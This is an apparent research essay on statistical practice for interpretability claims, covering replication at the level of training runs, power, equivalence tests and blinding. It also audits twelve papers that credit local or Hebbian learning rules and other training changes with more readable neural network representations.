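A trained network may have thousands of units, but they all come from one weight initialisation and one ordering of the training examples. For a claim about a training method, the unit of replication is therefore the training run. As Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) put it in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, "sample size is where you randomise". They found pseudoreplication, which is counting repeated measurements within one experimental unit as independent, in 46% of the 200 animal studies they sampled. Only 22% had clearly replicated the right unit.

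Suppose a researcher trains one network with each rule, measures 1,000 units in each network, and finds that average selectivity differs by 0.03. If selectivity varies between units with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the difference, calculated across units, is 0.011, and the difference looks significant (p = 0.007). But if the network average varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, two networks trained with the same rule would differ by at least 0.03 about 29% of the time.

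Real data show similar gaps. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), intervals from resampling models were two to three times wider than those from resampling pairs of models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained the same recipe with new seeds and found that the variation from training was about twice the variation from sampling test questions.

The simplest solution is to average the units in each network and analyse the averages. A mixed-effects model can keep the individual units while treating the network as the level of replication. Neuroscientists do this with cells from the same animal, as in *Dose- and state-dependent enhancement of hippocampal CA1 pyramidal neuron excitability*. Both methods require more than one network per arm.

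Lazic and colleagues add that testing whether outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice requires several strains of each, because many mice from one strain only show what that strain is like. Similarly, a claim about local learning rules in general requires testing several local rules, because a hundred runs of Forward-Forward only provide evidence about Forward-Forward.

Measurement also adds noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one sparse autoencoder five times with different random seeds. For scores based on automated descriptions, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.016 to be reliably different. For one metric based on removing features, they had to differ by at least 0.083, although the average score was only 0.094. Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder variants three times each. On several metrics, a different variant scored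 best with each of the three training seeds.

Measuring each network repeatedly reduces only part of this noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the variance due to training seeds from the variance due to evaluation. In a simpler version, n networks measured m times each have an average score with variance

σ²(run)/n + σ²(measurement)/(nm).

If the standard deviation is 0.02 between training runs and 0.01 between measurements of the same network, measuring five networks once each gives a standard error of 0.010 for the mean. Repeating the measurements can't lower it below 0.009, but training five more networks and measuring each once lowers it to 0.007.

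### How many runs to train

For two arms of equal size, the number of runs needed in each is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With σ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.03, the formula gives 7. It treats σ as known, though, and estimating σ from so few runs raises the requirement to 9. With five runs per arm, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 55%.

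The table uses the same approximation for other differences, all with σ = 0.02. The last column gives the number of runs needed for an equivalence test, which is explained below. Where the table lists only a few runs, adding one or two is wise.

| Difference or margin | Runs per arm to detect it | Runs per cell to detect an interaction of this size in a 2 × 2 design | Runs per arm to rule it out |
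|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 32 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 126 | 69 |

Estimating an interaction as precisely as a difference between two cells takes twice as many runs per cell, because an interaction combines four noisy averages instead of two. The 0.13 interaction in the invented example would still be clear with five runs per cell, since its 95% interval would be about 0.09 to 0.17.

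The value of σ should come from retraining the unchanged baseline with several seeds. With one run per cell, the usual method estimates the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most of them are zero. In Sengupta's results, this method gave a standard deviation of about 0.020, while repeated runs gave 0.0036. The first estimate was too high because many of the effects were real, and the benefit of extra normalization became clear only with the repeats.

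Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. *Memory or a Clock?* fixed its plan before any run started and trained both architectures on the same 30 seeds to compare them pair by pair. Pairing helps only if networks with the same seed tend to get similar scores. If the correlation is 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.03 takes about six pairs instead of nine runs per arm. Two training rules may change the same starting weights so differently that the correlation is close to zero, in which case pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs.

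### Showing that a rule has no effect

Many useful ablations should show that the new rule adds nothing. A non-significant difference is weak evidence for this, because a small experiment often misses a real effect. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher sets a margin in advance, such as ±0.03, and tests separately whether the effect is above −0.03 and whether it is below +0.03. If both tests are significant, the two rules are equivalent for practical purposes.

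The same check can use a confidence interval. Krishnamachari recommends requiring the whole 95% interval to lie inside the margin, while two tests at the 5% level correspond to a slightly less strict 90% interval. Suppose the new rule scores 0.01 higher than backpropagation, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. With five runs per arm, the 95% interval is −0.019 to 0.039, so the difference isn't significant, but an effect of 0.035 is still possible. With 20 runs per arm, the interval is −0.003 to 0.023, which rules out an effect as large as 0.03.

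A difference can also be both significant and negligible. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that a difference test and an equivalence test can both reject their null hypotheses on the same data. With 60 runs per arm, the interval around 0.01 would be 0.003 to 0.017, so the rule would have a real effect that was too small to matter.

The margin must not depend on how much data the researcher collects. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* derived its margin from the number of trials and the desired power, so fewer trials would have produced a wider margin. A margin set this way describes which effects the experiment could rule out, but the reader still has to judge whether effects inside it would matter.

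### Blind scoring and random units

Raters who hope that one network will prove more interpretable may find meanings in its units more readily, so they should not know which network a unit came from. A program can draw units at random from every network, mix them and remove the labels. The mix should also include units from untrained networks as a null baseline. Lazic and colleagues found that 87% of the animal studies they examined did not report any blinding.

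Even with labels removed, an experienced rater could recognize first-layer weights learned from whitened images, unless the researchers first convert all the weights to the coordinates of the original image.

Hand-picked examples cause a similar problem, since almost any network has a few attractive units. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) selected 114 saved states of its networks with a mechanical rule fixed before training them. Units could also be selected by a simple rule, such as taking the first 50 live units in a random order generated from a published seed. The number of dead units should be reported beside the scores.

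Searching through many units has the same effect as picking by hand. If 1,000 units have no relation to a concept, about 50 of them will still pass a test at the 5% level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by comparing each feature with a synthetic "knockoff", which has similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. Of 512 highly active features in a small language model, 129 passed a procedure designed to keep false discoveries to about 10%. That limit depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. The count comes from one autoencoder on one model, so it can't show whether another training run would produce a similar number.

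### Guidance from interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have recently begun to propose their own statistical standards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study that, without correcting for multiple tests, found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The paper reproduces the problem in a language model with random weights, where uncorrected tests link parts of the model's activity to the sentiment of film reviews. It recommends stating exactly what an analysis is meant to estimate, reporting how the result varies with seeds, data and analysis choices, and testing the result against explicit null baselines.

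These checks can take little compute. Randomly rotating a layer's activity needs no retraining, and 20 rotations are enough for a test at the 5% level. If the real network scores higher than all 20 rotated versions, the p-value is 1/(20 + 1), or about 0.048.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in language models on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and found that the circuits often differed substantially. They recommend routinely resampling and reporting stability. Resampling is useful for a claim about one trained network, but a claim about a training method also needs retraining, because resampling the data can't show how a network with different starting weights would have turned out.

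### Three tiers of controls

The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs and a smallest effect of interest of 0.03. The compute figure in brackets includes tuning, with 20 trials, each a fifth as long as a full run, for every combination of settings.

| Tier | Controls | Cost in full training runs | Conclusion it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The ordinary baseline, the full new recipe, and backpropagation with everything else from the new recipe, with nine runs each; untrained networks; randomly chosen units | 27 (39) | Whether this recipe beats the baseline on this dataset, and whether the rule contributes to the gain |
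| Adequate | The 16-cell factorial design with five runs per cell; untrained networks; blind scoring; an equivalence margin fixed in advance | 80 (144) | How much the rule adds on average, and whether its effect depends on encoding, normalization or width |
| Strong | Everything in the adequate tier, plus two local rules and their backpropagation controls at three widths on three datasets, with three runs each; comparison at matched loss; a test with people | 188 (396) | Whether the effect holds for a second rule, on other datasets and at equal loss, and whether people benefit from it |

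The half-fraction with the extra control arm falls between the minimum and adequate tiers. It requires 45 runs, or 81 with tuning. It estimates the rule's average effect well but can't identify which pair of factors interacts.

Tuning takes a large part of this compute. Sengupta avoided much of the tuning by choosing one learning rate for each optimizer and using it in every architecture. This is reasonable if a few spot checks show that the best rate barely changes between cells. Otherwise, an apparent effect of normalization or width may be due to a poorly chosen learning rate.

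Even the strong tier takes only a day or two on one machine for a small digit classifier that trains in a few minutes, but the minimum tier may already require too much compute for a large language model. Researchers who can't run the minimum tier can still make the recipe claim, as long as they don't attribute the gain to the update rule.

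## Auditing published claims and counting the outcomes

No published audit seems to have counted how often reported gains in interpretability from alternative training algorithms survive controls like these. Coding a small set of papers by the same rules, using the comparisons already in them, can give a rough first answer.

### The sampling rule and the coding sheet

To qualify for the sample, a paper must train networks with a local learning rule, a brain-inspired method, or a different optimizer or search procedure. It must also credit that method with a more readable, selective, modular or otherwise better organized representation. Claims of sparsity or resemblance to the brain count too, because authors often treat these as signs of such a representation.

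The rule leaves out SoLU and weight-sparse transformers, which change the model more than the way it learns. It also leaves out optimizer studies that claim only better accuracy, robustness or transfer. The sample is a non-random set of twelve papers whose designs are known in enough detail to code.

For each paper, the coding sheet records:

- the change that the authors credit with the gain;
- which other factors the compared networks share, including objective, encoding, normalization, width, accuracy and tuning;
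- which null baselines the authors scored, such as an untrained network or the raw inputs;
- how many independently trained networks the interpretability result rests on;
- the outcome.

Each claim has one of four possible outcomes. The gain survives if most of it remains when the networks differ only in the change credited for it. The gain is partly explained by other factors if a substantial part of it appears without that change. Another factor explains the gain if nearly all of it appears without the credited change, or if algebra or a corrected analysis rules that change out as the cause. The outcome is unclear if no comparison separates the credited change from everything else. Each outcome applies to the paper's own measure, even if that measure is only loosely related to interpretability.

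### A full audit: group-contrastive Forward-Forward

Tang and colleagues make the most direct claim in the sample in their paper on group-contrastive Forward-Forward (July 2026). They report that their biologically plausible algorithm produces monosemantic neurons, as they had predicted from their argument about the brain.

Tang and colleagues' module has three layers and takes CLIP embeddings as input. Class labels route images to separate groups of neurons, and a contrastive objective then makes the neurons in each group distinguish between images of the same class. They selected units by CLIP similarity and had two language models judge 430 of them. The average scores were 0.829 and 0.824.

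The two judges gave the same verdict 91.0% of the time, but judges who each answer yes about 83% of the time would agree on about 71% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.687, or about 69% of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is evidence that the measurement was reasonably consistent, but it doesn't show what caused the high scores, and two language models may make the same mistakes.

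It is unclear how Tang and colleagues arrived at 430 units. They describe selecting 20 units per layer, which gives 60 for a three-layer module, or 120 if they did this for both image collections in their appendix. No number of layers gives 430, because 430 is not a multiple of 20. It is not a multiple of 3 either, so the three layers cannot have contributed equally. Some units may have dropped out after selection, and the reason would then affect the score. If, for example, the researchers selected 480 units and 50 dropped out because they had no clear meaning, counting those 50 as failures would lower the score from 0.829 to 0.743.

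The scores also do not fit one yes-or-no verdict per unit. With 430 verdicts, 356 positive ones would round to 0.828 and 357 to 0.830, so 0.829 is impossible. So are 0.824 and the 91.0% agreement. The judges may have given several verdicts on each unit, in which case 0.829 is not the share of units that are monosemantic.

Selection by CLIP similarity is a larger problem. Images that are similar by CLIP's measure will usually be similar by another model's too, so this step favours units that the judges will rate highly. On any roughly bell-shaped score, the best 20 of 1,000 units average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, whether or not the module was trained. The result therefore describes the method's best units rather than its typical ones.

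Several parts of the recipe could have made those units readable without local learning. CLIP's embeddings already represent many of the things that captions name, and the routing adds class information. Tang and colleagues' first-layer examples include a unit for eggnog, which is one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a neuron in the eggnog group could respond to eggnog largely because of how the labels divided the images.

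The deeper examples are harder to attribute to routing alone. A second-layer unit responds to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, which Tang and colleagues describe as things that fasten or link. But someone looking at five of 1,000 classes can often find a theme after the fact. If the unit represents fastening, it should also respond to ImageNet's classes for buckles, safety pins and combination locks. A third-layer unit responds to water in the background whatever is in the foreground, which a simple class detector would not do. CLIP's embeddings could easily contain that information, though, since captions often mention lakes and beaches.

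Tang and colleagues attribute the method's monosemanticity to "architectural constraints rather than sparsity". That explanation gives little support to their original biological hypothesis, because a network trained by backpropagation can have the same routing, layers and contrastive losses.

The paper does compare its algorithm with backpropagation on accuracy. Networks trained from scratch with the new algorithm reached 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on CIFAR-100, against 87.9% and 65.9% for backpropagation. The paper reports no such comparison for interpretability, and its appendix adds only more example images from STL-10 and ImageNet, so we can't tell whether the new algorithm yields more interpretable networks.

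The runs in this table would settle most of the question. Each needs the same judges and the same selection procedure as the original.

| Run | What an equally high score would mean |
|---|---|
| The same module and losses, with derivatives flowing through all three layers | Local learning is unnecessary |
| The same module, with images routed by shuffled labels | Class information in the routing is unnecessary |
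| The same module without training | Neither the rule nor the objective is responsible |
| CLIP's own coordinates, scored as units | The embeddings already had equally readable units |
| Randomly chosen units from the trained module | Selection did not inflate the score |

Only the first run isolates the update rule. The CLIP embeddings only need to be computed once, so all of these runs should take little compute by the standards of current research.

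### Sparse weights with and without a Hebbian rule

The next claim has a much better control. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, trained digit classifiers with a competitive Hebbian rule. Each hidden weight changes by

Δw = η · z · (x − r),

where x is the input through that weight, z is the receiving unit's activity, and r is what the whole layer's activity and weights already predict for that input. Units therefore learn what the others have not yet captured. The output layer combines a similar rule with random weight changes, which it keeps or reverses according to their effect on the error.

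Inoue and colleagues report that sparsity, a lognormal distribution of weights and Dale's law all arise "without requiring explicit enforcement". (Dale's law, as they use it, means that a neuron's outgoing connections are all excitatory or all inhibitory.) But their procedure sets every negative weight to zero after each update, so all connections are excitatory by definition. This step also creates sparsity directly, because a weight that the updates keep pushing down ends up at exactly zero.

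Inoue and colleagues also trained a backpropagation network with the same ban on negative weights. About 90% of its weights were also zero, and a lognormal curve fitted the remaining weights closely too. An earlier Hebbian method, by Krotov and Hopfield, produced only about 67% zeros under the same constraint. The Hebbian rule is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching about 90%. The ban on negative weights explains the gain in sparsity.

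The constrained networks had similar accuracy when both used an output layer trained by backpropagation (94.20% for the Hebbian network and 94.47% for the backpropagation network), which makes the comparison more convincing. With ten hidden layers, the Hebbian network reached 91.33%, but the backpropagation network reached only 11.35%, which is close to chance. Because that network failed to train, it provides little evidence about what backpropagation would learn at that depth.

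The rule may still affect other properties. The Hebbian network was more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in the image, and weight sparsity cannot explain this if both networks are equally sparse. Its weight pictures also emphasized the centres of digits, while those of the backpropagation network emphasized the edges. But Inoue and colleagues did not score the readability of individual units, and they do not state how many networks each result is based on.

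### A cluster plot as evidence of interpretability

In *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, Nimmo and Mondragón (2025) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with Hebbian rules and used UMAP, which places similar activity patterns close together on a two-dimensional map. Images of the same class formed distinct clusters for their best Hebbian network, while the classes overlapped for the backpropagation network. From these maps alone, they draw the broader conclusion that Hebbian learning "offers greater interpretability and explainability compared to backpropagation".

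The Hebbian and backpropagation networks had the same architecture and the same average accuracy of 75.2%, so accuracy is unlikely to explain any difference in their interpretability. But only the Hebbian network received whitened images, and it also had competition between channels and lateral inhibition.

Whitening is probably not essential for the clusters. A second Hebbian network, with soft competition and no whitening, formed clusters that were at least as clear. A third, with hard competition, whitening and a narrower architecture, formed much weaker ones and reached only about 60% accuracy. So a Hebbian rule alone does not guarantee clear clusters, and architecture may matter a lot. The missing controls are an untrained network and a backpropagation network with whitened inputs.

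Even with those controls, the plots would reveal little about individual units. UMAP uses distances between activity patterns, so its plots would not show a change like the rotation of AlexNet's units.

All the plots also come from one fixed seed. Nimmo and Mondragón trained each main network with five seeds, so they could have measured the clustering in all of them, for example by counting how often an image's nearest neighbours belong to its class. They used the five seeds only to analyse accuracy, and they counted too many data points in that analysis.

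Their main tests use the last ten epochs of every run. The test statistic for several comparisons is 74.26, the highest value possible with 50 observations on each side, so they must have treated ten epochs from each of five networks as 50 independent observations. With one value per network, the highest possible statistic is 6.82, and the p-value would be about 0.009 instead of 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. They also tested the final epoch alone, correctly using five values per method, and found no significant difference between the best Hebbian network (75.6%) and backpropagation (76.9%) at their strict threshold of 0.01.

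The question of interpretability remains open. The clusters may well be real, but the design cannot tell whether the Hebbian rule produced them.

### Explanations from a Forward-Forward network

Some claims concern explanations of a network's decisions rather than its individual units. In *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024) trained spiking networks with Forward-Forward and developed a way to show why an image looks unlike the training data. They argue that the highly selective neurons make these explanations easy to interpret.

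Their method trains a separate network, the decoder, to reconstruct digits from the activity of the first Forward-Forward layer. Given an unusual image, it searches for an activity pattern ℓ that minimizes

‖D(ℓ) − x‖ + α · d(ℓ, class),

where x is the image, D(ℓ) is the decoder's reconstruction, and d is the distance from ℓ to the nearest stored activity pattern for the chosen class. The explanation is the difference between the image and the final reconstruction. If someone adds a small white square to a picture of a 7, the reconstruction should be a clean 7, so the square stands out.

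The decoder may explain most of this result. It learned only from clean digits, so it is bad at reconstructing stray squares, whatever network supplies the activity. Even an untrained layer of 1,400 neurons would probably preserve enough of a 784-pixel image for a decoder to reconstruct it. The obvious controls are to fit the same decoder to an untrained layer and to a layer trained by backpropagation. A simpler control is to subtract the most similar training image.

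Terres-Escudero and colleagues ran no such comparison for the explanations. They judged the pictures by eye, adjusted α by hand for each experiment, and chose the examples that showed the method's characteristics most clearly. The eight published examples show that the method can work, but not how often it does or whether Forward-Forward helps, so the outcome for this claim is also undetermined.

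The same work contains a hint that the objective affects selectivity. With a bounded version of goodness, based on average firing rates, more neurons were active on each image and they were less specialized. But the published activity plots compare a spiking network with bounded goodness to a non-spiking network with ordinary goodness, so the type of neuron changed too.

A larger comparison strengthens the hint. Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and Garcia-Bringas, in *On the Improvement of Generalization and Stability of Forward-Only Learning*, trained Forward-Forward networks with three formulas for turning goodness into a probability, and tested each formula with 36 combinations of activation and goodness function. Average Hoyer sparsity was 0.750 with the original formula. The other two formulas were used in a variant that divides each layer into units for positive and negative data, where average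 sparsity was 0.643 with one and 0.967 with the other. All these networks learned locally, so the 0.324 difference between the two versions of the variant must come from the objective.

Part of that 0.967 may reflect inactive units. The paper also averages each layer's activity over many images and computes the sparsity of the average, which was 0.622 for the sparsest version and 0.207 for the original. It interprets the higher value as a sign of specialization, but many units that never or hardly ever fire would also raise it.

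### Modules produced by a wiring cost

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, borrowed a different idea from the brain, where long connections are expensive. Their brain-inspired modular training gives every neuron a position in space and adds a cost to the loss that is roughly

λ Σ d · |w|,

where d is the length of a connection, w is its weight and λ sets the strength of the cost. A weight of 0.5 costs 0.05 over a distance of 0.1 but 0.4 over a distance of 0.8. On small tasks, such as computing a formula with independent parts, the trained networks divide into modules that are visible in a drawing of their connections.

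These networks still learn by backpropagation, and the paper attributes the gain in interpretability to the wiring cost, so there is no new update rule to confound the result. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary network. On this evidence, the gain holds up, at least for the small networks shown.

During training, the method also swaps the positions of neurons when this shortens their connections. Swapped neurons keep all their weights, so a swap changes the drawing and the later penalty on connection length, but not the network's output. Some of the order visible in the drawing could therefore come from a tidier layout. A fair baseline would use an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights and the same swaps.

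Follow-up work by Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), *Growing Brains*, makes a layout effect less likely to be the whole explanation. They applied the method to recurrent networks and found that neurons with similar functions ended up close together and connected. The method also balanced sparsity and task performance better than an L1 penalty did.

### Evolved networks and the path they took

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) replaced gradient descent. It studied small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so each network draws one picture. Each hidden unit also produces a value at every pixel, which lets us see exactly what the unit does.

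Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues then trained networks with the same layout by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the networks were organized differently inside. In an evolved network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the network trained by gradient descent, similar changes distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization "fractured" and "entangled".

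This shows that two networks with the same output can differ greatly in readability, but it does not isolate the effect of the search algorithm. The evolved networks had no fixed target, started small and grew, and passed through a long series of simpler pictures. People chose which networks survived, and may well have favoured those that produced meaningful variations, since these lead to more interesting offspring. The skull is also one of the most successful pictures from a very large collection.

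An older experiment suggests that the target matters a great deal. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took pictures that people had evolved on Picbreeder and made them fixed targets for the same evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm largely failed to reproduce them, so it was evidently not enough without open-ended selection.

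The missing experiment is to train a network by gradient descent on each ancestor of the skull image in turn, letting the network grow as the evolved one did. If the trained network had a unit for the mouth, the sequence of images would explain the difference rather than gradient descent. Until someone runs this experiment, we can't tell whether the algorithm caused it.

### The count

The table adds the papers examined earlier.

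| Paper | Credited change | Closest control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Group-contrastive Forward-Forward | None for interpretability | Cannot be told |
| Tosato and colleagues | Forward-Forward | Backpropagation on a goodness objective | Partly explained |
| Inoue and colleagues | Competitive Hebbian rule | Backpropagation with the same ban on negative weights | Another factor: the ban |
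| Nimmo and Mondragón | Hebbian rule with competition | Backpropagation on unwhitened images | Cannot be told |
| Terres-Escudero and colleagues | Spiking Forward-Forward | None for the explanations | Cannot be told |
| Miličević and Grbić | "Hebbian" term in the loss | Ordinary training, without an activity penalty | Another factor, not yet isolated |
| Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev | Hebbian autoencoder | Standard autoencoder, compared on reconstruction | Cannot be told |
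| Leutenegger | Local learning | Backpropagation with the same architecture and images | Another factor: image size and a normalization error |
| Liu, Gan and Tegmark | Wiring cost | The same training without the cost | Survives |
| Ranka and colleagues | Topographic penalty | The same training without the penalty | Partly explained |
| Pascanu and colleagues | Shampoo optimizer | SGD and AdamW from the same starting weights | Survives, for rank and overlap |
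| Kumar and colleagues | Open-ended evolution | Gradient descent on the finished picture | Cannot be told |

The interpretability gain holds up in two of the twelve papers. Another factor partly explains it in two others and fully explains it in three. In the remaining five, the outcome cannot be determined.

The outcomes differ by the cause each paper credits. Eight papers credit local or Hebbian learning, and none of their gains survives in full. Another factor explains three of these gains and partly explains a fourth, and the cause of the remaining four cannot be determined. Both surviving gains come from the other four papers. One is the effect of a penalty on networks trained by backpropagation. The other is an optimizer's effect on the rank and overlap of activity, not on readability.

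"Cannot be told" means only that the published comparison would look much the same whether or not the credited change was responsible. The claim may still be true. Local learning could turn out to have contributed a great deal to Tang and colleagues' units, and the missing run might confirm it.

Few of the results have much replication. Tosato et al. and Pascanu et al. each trained ten networks per arm, Leutenegger trained five, and Ranka et al. trained three. The cluster plots come from one network per method, and Tang et al. describe a single trained module.

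The percentages would be uncertain even if the twelve papers were a random sample. The claims held up in two papers (17%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 45%) and could not be judged in five (42%, with an interval from 19% to 68%). The sample is also not random, because several papers were chosen for controls that looked weak or results that had been corrected, which probably makes the field look worse than it is. A broader inclusion rule that admitted weight-sparse transformers would add a gain that held up fairly well at equal loss.

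Some codes are also debatable, and no second coder has checked them. The case against the "Hebbian" term of Miličević and Grbić rests on algebra because nobody has run the matching control. A stricter coder would put that paper under "cannot be told", and might move the optimizer study there too because it did not measure interpretability. The counts would then be one, two, two and seven. Neither change would affect the finding that there is no clean survivor among the local-learning papers.

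### Two larger audits of neighbouring fields

Researchers in two related fields have gone further and retrained the competing methods. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) studied methods meant to make each coordinate of a representation stand for one property of an image, such as the size or colour of an object. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets.

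The random seed and the penalty strength affected the scores more than the choice of method. A model trained with a lucky seed and a poor penalty strength could outscore one trained with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength. A paper that trained a few models per method could therefore easily have picked the wrong method as the best. It was also unclear whether more disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, so even a real gain in the score may have had little practical value.

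Locatello and colleagues also proved that disentanglement without labels is impossible unless the method or the data favours certain solutions. The simplest case resembles the rotated AlexNet. If the true properties follow independent bell curves of equal width, any rotation of them does too, so no one can tell from the data which coordinates are the real ones. Something else in the training recipe has to align the properties with the coordinates. This is a good reason to expect that ordinary details of a recipe can change how readable single units are.

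The second audit concerned metric learning, which NM-Hebb uses in its second phase. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) noted that papers from the previous four years often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Many of those papers changed the underlying network or the size of its output along with the loss, and some used the test data to decide when to stop training.

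Musgrave and colleagues compared more than a dozen losses using the same network, output size and batch size. They tuned each one with 50 rounds of automated search, chose settings without looking at the test data, and repeated the final training ten times. They found that the improvements over time were "marginal at best". The contrastive loss, from 2006, performed about as well as much newer ones.

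Both audited fields had the same weaknesses as many of the twelve papers here, which changed several things at once and used too few seeds or tuned the baseline too little. In both fields, the apparent differences between methods shrank considerably under fair conditions. This is a reason to expect some of the five undecided gains to shrink too, though neither audit shows that claims about local learning will fail in the same way.

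An audit of this kind would be feasible for most of the claims in the table, because the networks are small. The minimum set of controls described earlier requires about 39 full training runs per claim, including tuning. All twelve claims would need about 468 runs, less than 4% of the number of models that Locatello and colleagues trained.
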